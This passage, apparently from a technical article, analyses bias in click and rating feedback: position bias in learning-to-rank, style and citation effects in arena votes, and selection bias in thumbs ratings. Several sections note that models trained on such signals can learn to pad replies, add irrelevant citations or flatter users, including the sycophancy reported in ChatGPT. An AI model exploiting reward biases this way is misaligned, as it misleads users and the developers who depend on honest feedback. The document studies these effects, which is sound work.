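A document with grade 4 adds 15 points at rank 1 but only 4.3 at rank 10.

The logs clearly contained position bias for the corrections to remove. The researchers estimated it with three versions of Agarwal and colleagues' intervention harvesting method and with EM. All four estimates showed attention falling steeply down the page.

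The researchers compared six corrections with three naive models. The pointwise model predicts each click separately, the listwise model compares all the results on the page, and LambdaRank compares pairs of results, with more weight on pairs whose order most affects the final score. The table shows DCG@10 for small rerankers that used features from the researchers' own language model.

| Training method | Naive | Corrected |
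|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.546 | Two-tower 7.639; EM 7.657; IPS 7.436 |
| Listwise | 7.844 | IPS 7.885; dual learning 7.890 |
| LambdaRank | 8.233 | Pairwise debiasing 8.216 |

Dual learning estimates relevance and position bias together, using each to correct the other. Pairwise debiasing learns separate weights for clicks and missing clicks at each rank. A two-tower model learns one score for relevance and another for position. The best correction in the table added 0.11 points, while switching from the pointwise method to LambdaRank without any correction added 0.69. Results with two other sets of features were similar, with some small gains and some small losses.

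BM25, a formula from the 1990s, beat all of these models. It scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for document length. With default settings and no training on clicks, it scored 9.544. Random order scored 6.693, so the best click-trained reranker closed only a little over half of the gap between random order and BM25. Some of the click-trained rerankers had the BM25 score as one of their inputs, but the best of those scored 7.810, so all of them ranked worse than BM25 alone.

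The researchers also trained six full language models from scratch with different corrections. Here the corrections made more difference, often for the worse.

| Correction | Pointwise model (DCG@10) | Listwise model (DCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.251 | 8.478 |
| IPS | 6.296 | 7.450 |
| Two-tower | 7.456 | not trained |
| Dual learning | not trained | 7.802 |

The two-tower correction helped, but the best of the six models had no correction. Each score comes from a single trained model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

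Both corrected pointwise models predicted clicks better than the naive one, with errors of 0.218 for two-tower and 0.222 for IPS against 0.227, but the IPS model ranked documents worse than random order. The pointwise rerankers also predicted clicks better but ranked documents little or no better. A model can improve its click predictions by learning that lower ranks get fewer clicks, without getting any better at telling good documents from bad ones. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) also warns that even a click model that fits the log very well may give biased estimates of how a new ranking would perform.

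### What might have gone wrong

The corrections may have failed because users do more than scan down a page. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, blame the rest of the page layout, which corrections for position ignore. For example, a result with a video takes up more space and often gets more clicks. Hager and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because position-based corrections still helped somewhat in earlier simulations with more complicated user behavior.

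The test data also differed from the training data. Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. The models learned from clicks on Baidu's top ten results, but the experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. This difference in documents could explain much of BM25's lead. Nearly every page in a top ten contains the query's words, so training on those pages does little to teach a model that matching words matter.

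Users and experts may also want different things. An expert grades how well a document matches a query, whereas a user may be looking for a page they can act on. If so, a correction could recover users' preferences perfectly and still not raise the expert score. This would fit with Google's gains in personal search, where success depended on users' behaviour. Hager and colleagues couldn't test the idea properly because so few queries had both clicks and expert grades.

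They considered two further explanations, which later work examined in detail. Clicks may not contain enough information to separate relevance from position, or Baidu's ranker may have been so good that its logs biased the models.

### When clicks can't separate relevance from position

Document B from the earlier example appears at rank 3, and users click it in 24% of searches. If B never appears at any other rank, several explanations fit this rate equally well.

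| Users who examine rank 3 | Users who would like B | Clicks at rank 3 | Predicted clicks at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 100% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Document A, which is always at rank 1, appeals to 30% of users, so B is better than A in the first row, equal to it in the second and worse in the third. More searches with the same ranking, however many, would only confirm B's 24% click rate. But if the engine sometimes shows B at rank 1, where everyone looks, B's click rate there will show which row is right.

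Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed probabilities. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when this holds for two-tower models, which companies such as YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have used. One network, the relevance tower, receives the query and the document. The other, the bias tower, receives the rank and sometimes other details, such as the type of device. The model adds their outputs:

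P(click on *d* at rank *k*) = σ(*b*_*k* + *r*_*d*),

where *b*_*k* is the bias score of the rank, *r*_*d* is the relevance score of the document, and σ is the logistic function. After training, the search engine ranks documents by *r*_*d* alone.

Only the sum affects the predicted clicks. If every document at rank *k* appears only at that rank, the model can add any number Δ_*k* to *b*_*k* and subtract it from the relevance scores of all those documents:

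*b*′_*k* = *b*_*k* + Δ_*k*,  *r*′_*d* = *r*_*d* − Δ_*k*.

Every prediction stays the same, but Δ can differ from rank to rank, so the relevance scores of documents at different ranks can change order, and the final ranking is partly arbitrary. Oosterhuis had pointed out a version of this problem in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022). Without swaps, infinitely many sets of parameters explain the clicks equally well, so a click model may never find the right set, however much data it gets.

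Now suppose one document appears at both ranks 1 and 3. It has a single relevance score, so *r*_*d* − Δ₁ must equal *r*_*d* − Δ₃, and therefore Δ₁ = Δ₃. This equality also applies to all the other documents at those two ranks.

Mouxiang Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that not every document has to appear at every rank. It is enough for the ranks to form a connected network, where two ranks are linked if some document appears at both. If some documents move between ranks 1 and 2, and others between ranks 2 and 3, then all three ranks must share the same Δ. This shared shift is harmless because it changes every relevance score equally, and engineers can remove it by fixing *b*₁ at 0. But if documents move only within the top three and within ranks 4 to 10, the two groups can have different shifts. The model can then compare documents within a group but not across groups.

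Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that similar documents can take the place of identical ones. If the relevance tower calculates its score from features, a document at rank 1 and a near-copy at rank 3 must get similar scores. Let *x*₁ and *x*₃ be their features, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the relevance score can change as the features change. A shift moves the two scores by Δ₁ and Δ₃, while both the old and the new scores may differ between the documents by at most *L* times the distance between them. Hence

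|Δ₁ − Δ₃| ≤ 2*L* × distance(*x*₁, *x*₃).

The closer the two documents are, the less freedom the model has. In simulations with a million searches, models that used features recovered the correct position bias even though the ranking never changed. A model with a separate relevance score for each document failed when the ranking was fixed but succeeded when some searches showed results in random order.

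This is less reassuring in practice, because documents described by hundreds of features are rarely close to one another, and a deep network's output can differ greatly between similar documents, making *L* large. Extra inputs to the bias tower also increase the number of combinations the data must link. Five positions, three content types and two device types produce 30 combinations.

Hager and colleagues thought this an unlikely cause of the Baidu results because their four estimates of position bias agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four methods assume the position-based model, and the researchers believe that documents on Baidu changed rank because of information missing from the dataset, not at random. If Baidu ranked a page higher for users it suited, the extra clicks would be partly due to the better match.

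### When a good ranker produces misleading logs

In several studies, two-tower models ranked worse when their training clicks came from a better search engine. This is worrying for companies, which continually try to improve their rankers. One earlier explanation was that good rankers put relevant documents at the top, so relevance and position become too closely linked for the model to separate.

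Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that this link does no harm by itself. The logging policy π(*d*, *k* | *q*) is the probability that the engine shows document *d* at rank *k* for query *q*. When training has finished, the errors for each document must balance out:

Σ over ranks *k* of π(*d*, *k* | *q*) × [true click rate − predicted click rate] = 0.

The errors at each rank must balance across documents in the same way. If the model can match the true click rate everywhere, every bracket is zero and the weights π make no difference. A good ranker and a bad one then lead to the same result, as long as the data also identify the parameters. If the model can't match the true rates, some errors remain, and the policy determines how training balances them.

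For example, suppose a search engine has data on which pages come from official websites, but the new model doesn't. Official pages appeal to 60% of the users who examine them, and other pages to 30%. All users examine the page at rank 1, and half examine the page at rank 2.

| | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Estimated examination of rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official page always first | 60% | 15% | 25% |
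| Random order | 45% | 22.5% | 50% |

The new model can't distinguish the pages, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks to position. When the official page is always first, the model estimates that only a quarter of users look at rank 2. IPS with this estimate would count each click there four times instead of twice and rank lower pages too high. When the order is random, official pages appear equally often at both ranks, so the estimate is correct.

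The simulations confirmed this pattern. In one test, the researchers gave the model too simple a formula for relevance. In another, they withheld 36 of the 136 features that the logging policy had used. The position-bias estimates were wrong in both tests, and they got worse as the ranking became less random. A ranker built to put the best documents last distorted the estimates just as much as a good one. The error therefore depends on how unevenly the ranker places documents and on what the model is missing.

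Part of the original finding came from how researchers ran their simulations. Some had created a "strong" search engine by sorting documents by the experts' grades, which the available features can't fully predict, so the engine had information that the new model lacked. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke used a ranker trained on the features instead, most of the decline disappeared.

One proposed correction weights each example by 1/π(*d*, *k* | *q*), as if every document had appeared equally often at every rank. When the ranking had some randomness, this removed the policy's influence but not the error from the faulty model. When the ranking was fixed, the weighting had no effect because it can't make up for placements that never occurred. Adding features reduces the information the model misses, but it also reduces the overlap between documents at different ranks, which the model needs to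 be identifiable.

Baidu's production ranker very likely used information that the public dataset lacks. The dataset doesn't include that ranker's scores, so nobody outside the company can say how much this affected the results.

### Newer results on real clicks

Later studies have found small gains from correcting for more than position. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, noticed that only about 1.2% of the Baidu sessions with clicks had more than two clicks. Many results on these pages are relevant, but users usually stop once they find a good one, so a missing click often means the user no longer needed that result.

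Their method, DualIPW, uses one weight for position and another for the whole search, which reduces the influence of searches that probably contain many good but unclicked results. They measured nDCG@10, which divides DCG@10 by the best possible score, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The naive model scored 0.4948, IPS 0.4925 and dual learning 0.4952, so correcting for position alone again made almost no difference. Methods designed to separate relevance from position scored between 0.4961 and 0.4983, and DualIPW scored 0.5020, about 1.5% above the naive model.

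One correction badly hurt performance, scoring only 0.4085. It assumed that a result is probably irrelevant if users almost certainly saw it and didn't click. A good search engine puts the most relevant results where users are most likely to see them, so this rule penalises relevant documents.

BM25 scored 0.4769 in this study, below the naive model. The models had different inputs, including the score of an already trained language-model ranker. BM25's earlier win therefore doesn't show that clicks are useless for training, since the result depends heavily on the model's other inputs.

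In *RewardRank*, Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of position bias. They train a reward model to predict whether a user will click anything on a page, given the whole arrangement of results, and then train a ranker to maximise that prediction, much as developers train an assistant against a reward model. On real Baidu clicks, their ranker scored 8.42 on DCG@10, against 8.23 for LambdaRank. They describe this as a new state of the art, but it is below the score of Hager and colleagues' naive language model (8.478) and well below that of BM25 (9.544).

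Relevance labels written by language models are now an alternative to clicks for training rankers. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025), Yu, Bi and colleagues trained one ranker on clicks from a private Baidu dataset, with a correction that separates relevance from position, and another on labels from the language model Qwen2.5-32B for the same kind of data. They tested both against human grades.

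| Queries | Trained on clicks (nDCG@10) | Trained on model labels (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.606 | 0.631 |
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The model labels worked better overall, but clicks worked better on frequent queries. Search engines already return many relevant pages for these queries, and the researchers argue that clicks help identify the most authoritative and useful ones, which is hard for a language model to do from the text. The human graders evidently valued some of the same qualities, so disagreement between users and experts can't fully explain the failures on Baidu. When the researchers combined the two sources and relied more on clicks for frequent queries, rankings improved for all three groups.

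## Do placement and presentation change which answer people prefer?

An assistant usually shows one reply at a time, unlike a search page, which shows a ranked list. Placement matters when a product shows two replies and asks the user to pick one, as ChatGPT occasionally does. The user's choice may then depend on where each reply appeared, as well as on its length, formatting and tone.

Placement and style need different remedies. The interface determines placement, so engineers can randomise it, and a model cannot affect it by changing what it writes. Style is part of the reply, so it stays with the text when engineers swap two replies, and a model trained on users' choices can learn to produce more of whichever style wins.

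### Top or bottom, left or right

Copilot Arena is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows programmers two completions from different language models as they type, one above the other. They can press Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected 11,604 of these choices from 1,642 users over three months. Users picked the top completion 86% of the time, although the order was random, so the top completions were no better on average.

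Tab is the easier keystroke, so the researchers checked whether people were pressing it by reflex. The median user took 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, which suggests that the choice wasn't automatic. But 6 seconds is long enough to read the top completion, find it good enough and never look at the other, as in the cascade model of search. The timing data fit this explanation. When the two completions were more alike, only the people who chose the bottom one took longer, presumably because they were comparing them.

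Paid raters seem much less sensitive to placement. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had workers in India compare answers in ten languages, and repeated 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. Over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. However, each verdict combined three workers' votes, and many of the comparisons were probably easy because the 30 models varied widely in quality.

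Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a similar test with 75 crowd workers and 750 pairs of answers. They counted a judgement as biased if the worker favoured the same position in both orders, such as the first answer both times. The rate was 20%, while random choices would give about 25%. This is weak evidence for or against position bias, because workers with no such bias who picked the answer they liked better 72% of the time would also choose the first answer in both orders for 20% of pairs (0.72 × 0.28). A position effect would make workers choose one position in both orders more often than the other, but the researchers give only the higher of these two rates for people.

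The tasks may explain much of the difference between programmers and raters. Raters are paid to compare, while programmers want to get on with their work. Code completions are also short and similar. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* that turning one option into the other took a median of 5 line edits for Copilot Arena completions and 123 for coding answers in a chat window. A ChatGPT user picking between two replies is unpaid, like the programmers, but sees two long texts, like the raters, so neither result can predict how strongly placement affects that choice.

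### What random order fixes

A constant *b* for the top position can be added to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(top chosen) = σ(*r*_top − *r*_bottom + *b*).

If two completions are equally good and the top one wins 86% of the time, then *b* = ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. If a company always put its new model's completions on top, a completion that users would choose only 14% of the time without position bias would win half of its comparisons.

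Randomizing the order prevents this, because each model benefits from the top position equally often. But position still affects individual votes. Suppose users would choose completion A over B 70% of the time if position had no influence.

| Placement | Votes for A |
|---|---|
| A on top | 93% |
| A at the bottom | 28% |
| Random order | 60.5% |

A still wins overall, but by a smaller margin. When B is on top, 72% of the votes go to B, the worse completion. With position bias, an analyst would need about four times as many votes to be equally sure that A is better. A reward model trained on these votes would learn a gap of 0.43 points between A and B instead of 0.85.

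Engineers can recover some of this information by recording which completion was on top and estimating *b* along with the scores. In the example, they would then need only about twice as many votes. The formula that Chi and colleagues give for their leaderboard has no term like *b*.

Placement could make the votes noisy. If the order is random and people are equally likely to vote in either arrangement, at most 64% of votes can go to the better completion. That is the 50% of votes cast when it is on top, plus the 14% of all votes that go to the bottom completion.

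Yet when Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 completion pairs again, the majority agreed with the original user on 25 (83%). The sample is small, and the annotators may also have favored the top completion. Another possibility is that programmers accept the top completion if it is good and otherwise ignore both. Most votes would then come from pairs with a good completion on top, and position would affect whether people vote as well as which completion they choose.

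### Slow replies

Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of completions took to appear, the less likely users were to accept either one. This is only a correlation, since models may be slower on long files, where good suggestions are also harder to write. Copilot Arena shows both completions only once both are ready, so a fast model can't win by appearing first. The researchers also paired fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

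When a product shows only one suggestion, a delay can look like poor quality. Suppose 40% of programmers would accept a suggestion that appeared at once, but a delay leads half of them to keep typing before it appears. Acceptance falls to 20%. Under the simplified Cursor reward described earlier, whose average is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, the reward falls from 0.15 to −0.05 if the log counts those who kept typing as rejections. Training would then discourage a suggestion that many programmers would have accepted without the delay.

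Some delays come from busy servers and are unrelated to the reply. Others occur because the model wrote more or reasoned for longer, which training can change.

### Length and formatting

The best-known attempt to separate style from substance comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by their Bradley-Terry scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added four measures of style to the model: length, headings, bold text and lists. With style control, the probability that model A beats model B is

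P(A wins) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₃*z*₃ + *c*₄*z*₄),

where *s* is a model's strength, each *z* is the difference between the two replies on one measure of style, and each *c* is the weight of that measure. For length,

*z* = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

This makes the difference relative. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the measures so that their weights are comparable. It estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes, but uses only the strengths in the ranking.

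Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the weights are per standard deviation, a reply that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer replies.

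The table shows how the overall ranks of some models changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models shared sixth place before the correction and ended up 14 places apart. A modest style effect can change a model's rank substantially because many models have almost the same score. Training can amplify the effect, as it did with flattery in the earlier example. If long replies score 0.25 points higher than otherwise equal short ones, their share rises from 50% to 92% at an optimisation pressure of 10.

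The preference for length depends on the task and the judge. In Koo and colleagues' study, crowd workers chose the longer answer only 52% of the time. Watts and colleagues found a slight preference for longer answers, which weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words. In chat-based coding, Mittal and colleagues found that people preferred shorter explanations, while AI judges preferred longer ones. A single length penalty would therefore be too strong for some conversations and too weak for others.

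### Tone

In April 2025, the platform, by then called LMArena, extended style control to emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena suggests this is because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me".

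These win rates don't account for which models wrote the cheerful replies, and those models may have been better. When the researchers controlled for the model, length and formatting, the weights for tone ranged from −0.043 to 0.029 and the weight for emoji was almost zero, compared with 0.238 for length. Adding tone and emoji to the controls still changed the ranking: Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

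### Citations that don't support the claim

Models that search the web can also make their replies look more credible by adding citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Chatbot Arena for these models over seven weeks and collected 12,652 votes. They randomised which reply appeared on the left and used the same kind of regression as LMSYS.

Users preferred replies with more citations (a weight of 0.209) and longer replies (0.334). The weight for length was only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact, which suggests that they value long answers less when the question is short.

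The researchers then tested whether users preferred replies with citations even when the citations were irrelevant. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each reply into claims, read the cited pages, and label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

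This is a problem for training because irrelevant citations are easier to produce. A model can earn nearly as much reward by citing any page on roughly the same topic as by finding one that supports its claim.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Replies with many citations may also cover more ground, and users may have voted for the coverage. The category of irrelevant citations is broad, including pages on related topics and claims that go slightly beyond what the page says, as well as links the model has no good reason to cite. Even so, the small gap between 0.29 and 0.27 suggests that few users check whether a source supports the claim.

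Replies that cited technical sites, blogs or social media also tended to get more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred a reply that cited a news outlet with more recent information over one that cited Wikipedia. The apparent bias against Wikipedia may therefore be partly a preference for current answers.

### Judging code by running it

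With code, users can look past presentation by running the program. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a platform that runs the code from two models and shows the results beside the code. Users can click through a website, play a game or edit the code before they vote. In the researchers' example, two models' code for a photo gallery looks reasonable as text, but only one version produces a working, attractive page. Like Copilot Arena, the platform waits until both results are ready.

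Zhuo and colleagues ranked models from 4,731 conversations in which people had run the code. No comparison group voted on the same code without running it, so the data can't show how often running it changed people's minds. Their test with and without code execution used AI judges, which had to predict whether the human voter chose A, B or a tie.

| AI judge | Correct from code alone | Correct with results |
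|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Most judges improved when they saw the results, including screenshots and error messages. This suggests people's votes depended on things that are hard to see in the code. InternVL3-78B got worse, perhaps because it handled the extra material badly.

Running code doesn't fully remove the influence of presentation. A user can see at once that a page fails to load, but may not notice a security flaw behind an attractive design. The web page's style may then affect the vote instead of the code's style.

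### When users have good reason to prefer a style

The main objection to style control is that longer answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. A heading can help a reader find the right paragraph, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Controlling for these features may therefore remove some real differences in quality.

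The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of better content. It gives each model a fixed strength, so it estimates the weight for length by comparing votes on the same models when their replies differ more or less in length. If a model writes more when it has more relevant information, its longer replies will win partly on content, and the weight for length will include that advantage.

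For example, suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.15 points because longer replies look more impressive and 0.10 points because they contain more useful information. The regression then estimates a weight of 0.25 for length. If model A's replies are always one unit longer than model B's and A wins 60% of the time, style control subtracts the full 0.25 and puts A's win rate at 54%. Subtracting only the 0.15 for appearance would give 56%. The regression can also underestimate how much length impresses users, for example if models ramble on questions they can't answer correctly.

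How much to correct for presentation also depends on what the data is for. A preference for clear headings needs no correction if the aim is to predict what users liked at the time, but if the aim is accuracy, it is a distortion whenever it leads users to choose a well-formatted mistake. A preference for irrelevant citations is more clearly a distortion, since most users would probably give them less credit if they checked the source.

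Experiments could separate some of these effects. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Researchers could randomly assign users to see the same answer with or without headings, or add an irrelevant link to half of the copies. Length is harder to test this way, because it is hard to halve an answer without removing something a reader might want.

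## Which replies get feedback, and what does silence mean?

Most replies get no reaction. The chance of a reaction depends on who the user is, what they are using the assistant for and how far the conversation has gone. It also depends on what the model tends to write, since users can only rate replies they see. Even honest ratings can therefore be misleading if the rated replies differ from the unrated ones.

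### When opinions affect who rates

Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, long before companies trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) treats every unrated item as having a hidden rating, the one the user would give if asked.

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. Ratings are missing completely at random if chance alone decides which ones appear. They are missing at random if the chance of a rating depends only on things in the data. For example, users might rate coding replies less often than travel replies, while the rated replies in each group are still typical of that group. An analyst can then estimate each group separately and combine the results. Ratings are missing not at random if the chance depends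 on the hidden rating itself, for example if

P(rated | user loved it) ≠ P(rated | user felt neutral),

even for items that look the same in the data. Splitting the data into groups no longer solves the problem.

Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, gave researchers a rare chance to see how users rate items they hadn't chosen to rate. Listeners could rate songs on a five-point scale as they played. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) asked listeners to rate ten more songs each, picked at random from a list of 1,000. Their version of the data has about 250,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate and 54,000 ratings of random songs. The random songs got far fewer high ratings. About 1,700 of the new ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated, and these mostly agreed with the old ratings,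 so the difference wasn't simply due to listeners becoming stricter.

Part of the gap arose because LaunchCast used ratings to decide what to play, so listeners heard more songs they were likely to enjoy. But listeners' opinions of a song also affected whether they rated it. In a survey, 65% of listeners said so, and their answers about particular kinds of song were consistent with this.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
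|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call the dip in the middle an apathy effect. Rating was the only way to influence what LaunchCast played, so listeners had good reason to rate songs they hated. The researchers expect the pattern to depend on what users gain by rating. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply usually brings less immediate benefit, so the pattern may differ for assistants.

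Testing a model on more ratings from the same source won't reveal the bias. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) simulated users who were 64 times more likely to rate a film they would give four or five stars than one they would give one star. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second made the much smaller mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Measured only on the films that users had rated, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better.

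Marlin and Zemel found something similar with real listeners. A model that ignored why ratings were missing was the most accurate on songs that listeners had chosen to rate, but on random songs it was less accurate than models that also estimated how opinions affect the chance of rating.

Schnabel and colleagues corrected the bias with inverse propensity scoring, using the chance that a user rates an item as the propensity. They estimated it with Bayes' rule:

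P(rated | rating *r*) = P(rating *r* | rated) × P(rated) ÷ P(rating *r*).

Suppose 30% of recorded ratings are five stars, users rate 2% of all songs, and 5% of all songs would get five stars if users rated everything. Users then rate 0.30 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 12% of the songs they would give five stars. The first two numbers are in the log, but estimating the third requires ratings of random songs. With about 2,700 such ratings from the Yahoo data, the correction cut the average squared error on the remaining random songs from 1.89 to 0.99.

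The researchers also tested a version that needs no random sample and instead uses characteristics of users and items to predict who rates what. In an experiment where 290 people shopped for a coat online, this version cut the squared error from 1.20 to 1.09. It assumes that the recorded characteristics explain the choice to rate, an assumption that fails if people's opinions of an item also affect whether they rate it.

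### How ratings can put two tasks in the wrong order

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 coding replies and 1,000 replies to people who use it for companionship. Coding users are satisfied more often, but companionship users are much more willing to press thumbs-up. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Coding | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that satisfy the user | 800 | 600 |
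| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 1% | 10% |
| Dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down | 5% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up | 8 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 8 |
| Approval among rated replies | 44% | 88% |

Companionship replies make up half of all replies but receive 79% of the ratings. They get more than seven times as many thumbs-up as the other half and twice the approval rate, although they satisfy fewer people. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to give higher scores to anything that resembles a companionship reply.

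Weighting each task by its share of traffic doesn't fix this, because coding still appears to be the weaker task. The weighted overall approval rate is 66%, close to the true 70%, but only because the errors for the two tasks nearly cancel out.

Ratings are more useful for comparing replies within a task. If a second coding model satisfied only 60% of users and the response rates stayed the same, it would get 6 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, clearly worse than the first model's 8 and 10. This comparison fails if one model's replies make users more likely to leave a rating, as a finished draft does compared with a clarifying question.

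A real company wouldn't know the response rates. In the coding log it would see 8 thumbs-up, 10 thumbs-down and 982 unrated replies, and all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |

Taking the approval rate at face value means assuming that both groups are equally likely to respond, as in the middle row. As with document B in the search example, we can't tell which row is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

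Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, found the same ambiguity when estimating a language model's quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They treated GPT-4's scores in a public dataset of replies as the truth, then simulated users who rated some topics and some kinds of reply more often than others. The plain approval rate was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. Statistical models that made only weak assumptions about response rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

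Their best method was off by only 4 to 13 points. It used rough prior knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, which the researchers say any company can get from its own feedback. But those two figures are the same in every row of the table above, so the method must also assume something about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. A company whose users respond differently could get a worse result.

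Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. They cite a product whose approval rate was 34% when its true quality was 83%, though both figures come from an earlier publication describing their own method. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the thumbs ratings users gave Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73.4% in November.

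But a high approval rate doesn't show how many users are satisfied. If satisfied and dissatisfied Claude users were equally likely to respond, about 76% were satisfied in October. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely to respond, 94% were satisfied, and if satisfied users were five times as likely, only 38% were. *Who's in Charge?* warns that raters are self-selected and that the replies they rate may not be typical. It uses the ratings to follow trends over time, which avoids the problem only if the mix of raters stays about the same.

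### When in a conversation people react

Nie and colleagues give the most detailed public account of how the timing and context of reactions can mislead a reward model. For Meta's AI characters, they trained a separate model for each of five reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. Most were binary classifiers, usually built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In a small study, the scores for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with those of the main reward model, which was trained on annotators' preferences. Both also tended to rise with each new version of the assistant. The reactions therefore contained useful information, but the researchers found four biases that made them unsafe to optimise directly.

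Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved their reaction for the final answer. Nie and colleagues call this delayed feedback. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with the answer when the assistant asks a question first, 60% are satisfied when it answers at once, and 5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up on the answer. Then 4% of the conversations that begin with a question end in a thumbs-up, compared with 3% of the others. But the question itself gets no thumbs-up, so a model trained on single replies will score it below the immediate answer. At Meta, the thumbs-up model favoured verbose replies over clarifying questions.

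Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the characters often thanked them, wished them good night or flattered them. A classifier can learn to associate these phrases with approval, although users may be reacting to the whole conversation. A language model trained on the classifier's scores could then use the phrases everywhere. The researchers compare this ending bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

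The other two biases come from a reply's context. Classifiers could predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, and they also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If a user was already delighted, even a poor next reply could get a high score.

These context effects should do less harm when a system compares several replies to the same message, because the replies share the same task and history. But a reply might still score higher by imitating a popular context, for example by being flirtatious. Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of any of the four biases, so it isn't clear which matters most.

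They used the user-signal models' scores for continuing and for thumbs-up to help rank candidate replies, and decided against using the models as rewards in reinforcement learning. This method, called rejection sampling, picks the best of several replies, as in best-of-*N*, but keeps it only if its score is high enough. The next version of the assistant then learns to imitate the kept replies. A biased score can still affect which replies the system keeps, but only among a few that an existing model has written.

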